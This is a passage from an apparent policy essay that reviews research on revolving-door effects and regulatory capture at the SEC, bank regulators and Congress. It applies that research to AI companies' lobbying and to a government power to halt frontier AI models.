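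The results mostly supported the skill explanation. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages than their colleagues. Their cases were about as likely to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases were tougher on all three measures. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for SEC work, damages were 28 per cent higher than when it did a typical amount, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 per cent more likely.

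Some enforcement outcomes, however, were weaker when lawyers who joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, where they had more access to senior officials, or when the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor more lenient than the rest.

The study could not show whether lawyers had protected a company by not bringing a case, because the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates without charging. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* notes that the SEC's inspector general found instances in which the revolving door seemed to help prevent enforcement, including one involving the Stanford Ponzi scheme. Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on the SEC inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

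Research on bank regulators is also mixed. Lambert's 2015 review describes a study by Shive and Forster, which found that financial companies that hired from a regulator were more likely to face action from it. The companies may have hired from the regulator because they expected trouble. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that career prospects explained why state bank supervisors were more lenient than federal ones.

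A halt order is mainly a decision about whether to act at all, a stage that deHaan and colleagues could not observe. Experts in frontier models also have fewer possible employers than SEC lawyers, who can win a hard case against one company and thereby impress law firms with hundreds of other clients. The reassuring result for SEC lawyers may therefore apply better to lawyers at the Commerce Department than to the researchers who test models.

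The prospect of a well-paid job can also affect who stays in office. Egerod's *The Lure of the Private Sector* found that US senators were more likely to leave for private jobs when similar former senators were doing well as lobbyists. The effect was strongest among senators who specialised in legislation. If AI companies and their lobbying firms pay well, Congress could lose some of the people best able to write a usable halt power, even if none of them ever did the industry a favour.

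### Research on capture in AI policy

Research on AI policy itself has mostly described how companies seek influence, without measuring the effect. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. It defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good policy would not count.

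Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about their influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture that David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important method. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and donations in only four.

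The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so the low figure for donations is probably out of date. One expert did mention a 2023 promise by Andreessen Horowitz to support like-minded candidates and oppose others, and said that many elected officials understood it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This resembles the signal that Gordon and Hafer described, because the firm conveyed its willingness to fight before spending the money. But it is one anonymous person's account, and it concerns legislators, not officials who enforce the law.

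The experts said much less about enforcement, because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. One expert worried that regulators would treat AI companies as they had treated earlier technology companies, which had sometimes broken existing rules for ten years. The expert said regulators had not understood what those companies were doing and had too few people to act. A power to order a halt could go unused for the same reasons, even if the industry made no threats.

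Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 examples, often alongside the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They called the situation an emergency but acknowledged that they had not measured how much capture occurs. The news articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when reporters were especially likely to write about lobbying. Many of the examples involved companies allegedly breaking or stretching privacy, copyright and other laws, which may harm the public but need not involve influence over a regulator.

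*Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) points out that few studies directly examine how companies lobby agencies that are writing rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied one public part of that process by collecting 2,664 written comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited.

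Tran and colleagues found little support in public comments for some scholars' fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. But a company that can explain its model to an official in person has less need to cite anything in a public comment. There are also no public comments on "is-informed" letters, which the Commerce Department uses to tell individual companies that they need a license for certain exports.

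AI may still be unusually prone to regulatory capture because, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The paper warns that lawmakers who regulate in haste may give those companies more influence. The June order only partly fits this description, because the government relied on Anthropic's engineers but also had its own testers.

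*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that many groups besides AI companies would want to influence a central AI regulator. It lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies, whose income AI could threaten. Some of them might welcome a halt for reasons unrelated to safety, which would make it politically easier to impose even if the evidence of danger were weak.
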